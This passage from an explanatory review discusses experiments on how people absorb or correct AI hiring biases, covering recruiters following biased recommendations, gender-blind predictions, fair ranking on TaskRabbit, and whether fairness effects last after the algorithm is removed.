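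The 528 participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

Without the AI's advice, participants favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. The figure was 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Participants also followed subtler bias closely, favouring White candidates in 75% of cases when the AI did so in 74%.

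In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, says, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The figures are more worrying, because participants followed the AI in roughly 85% to 90% of cases even when it showed about the most obvious bias possible, recommending every candidate of one race and none of another.

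However, following the AI had almost no downside for participants. The four good candidates were equally qualified and participants had to favour one pair, so any hint could break the tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow it to a worse choice. It also can't show whether people stayed biased once the advice was gone, because the round without AI always came first.

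Many employers rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. In a survey that Wilson cites, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, in which the research team discusses its results, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve the problem. That seems right for a reviewer with four minutes and a ready-made list, but less clearly so for recruiters who mostly run their own searches, as those at Jobindex did. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

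### When people put the bias back

Removing gender from an algorithm may not help if the person reading its output still knows who is a woman. The Max Planck Institute's *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2025) announces a talk on research by Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess that used a formal model and a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, people who saw gender-blind predictions still underrated women, while predictions made separately for women and men corrected this.

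Suppose women and men with a certain résumé both score 70 on average in a work test, but an employer believes women score 10 points lower. A gender-blind program predicts 70 for everyone with that résumé. The employer assumes this is an average of the two sexes and guesses 75 for a man and 65 for a woman. If the program instead makes separate predictions for women and men, and both are 70, the employer has no reason to adjust either number.

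In the formal model, leaving gender out of the prediction can even widen the gap between the sexes. If women with that résumé actually averaged 74 and men 66, a prediction of 70 for both would hide the women's advantage from an employer who expected men to do better.

This remedy corrects a mistaken belief, but an employer who simply prefers to hire men can ignore an accurate prediction as easily as a gender-blind one. It also needs a fair measure of performance. If managers' biased verdicts are the only records, as at the imaginary company, separate predictions for each sex would repeat the bias. When nobody has a fair measure, hiding gender from both the algorithm and the employer may work better. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, hiding applicants' names alone nearly eliminated the gap in ratings.

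### Balanced lists and employers' preferences

An employer's preferences can also weaken the effect of a balanced list. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* with 1,079 people acting as employers. Participants saw real profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom, and participants picked their top four for shopping, staffing an event or helping with a house move.

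Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some saw a random one and some saw a "fair" ranking. The fair ranking fills the list from the top with the most relevant person available, while keeping each sex's share close to a target, here 42% women. If the three women start in the last three places, this rule moves them up to third, fifth and eighth.

Fair ranking generally led people to choose more women. It had less effect for jobs where participants persistently preferred one gender, and more when the women's profiles resembled the men's. In one list, the men had completed an average of about 306 tasks and the women 63. Ranking a woman higher doesn't change her work record, so if women have had fewer jobs because of past bias, employers will still see the effects of that bias in the new list.

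Some participants applied their own ideas of fairness. A few picked people from the bottom of the list to give beginners a chance. Others knowingly discriminated against one sex in one job and made up for it in another, which might balance the totals but doesn't help a woman who wanted the first job. Sühr and colleagues also cite earlier research by Peng and others, who found that showing employers more candidates from an underrepresented group sometimes corrected the imbalance, but that bias persisted in certain jobs.

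For this experiment, Sühr and colleagues looked for lists with few women near the top, so that fair ranking would have room to make a difference. The participants were also paid to imagine hiring someone, and people who will actually have a stranger in the house may care more about gender or experience than they did.

### After the fair system is gone

Algorithms might also help people unlearn a bias. Vlasceanu and Amodio's balanced pictures reversed a belief that people already held, which is encouraging. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. People felt that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally, so they may be slower to notice when they are learning a bias.

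But participants in these studies answered while they were still using the algorithm or right after seeing the pictures. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last. A recruiter who rates women fairly while a fair score is on the screen could return to old habits once the score is gone. Researchers could test this by having recruiters use a fair system for some months, taking it away, and then comparing their ratings of matched men and women with those of recruiters who never had it.

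It is also unclear whether working under a female AI manager changes what people think of women who lead. UNESCO's argument about voice assistants depends on this kind of carry-over from AI to women. Taking orders from a female AI could make women's authority seem more normal, or workers who resent the AI's decisions could hold those decisions against the next woman who manages them.

The experiments by Cui and Yasseri and by Han and colleagues can't settle whether an AI manager's gender changes how people see women leaders in general, because after the award participants rated the manager they had just dealt with. A proper test would randomly assign workers an AI manager with a man's or a woman's voice for several weeks, and later have them rate human candidates for a management job in what looks like a separate task. It would need a large sample because the effect is probably small. Participants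 in Han and colleagues' text experiment rated managers called "she" and "he" about the same, and if an AI's gender hardly affects how people see the AI, it is unlikely to have much effect on how they see women.
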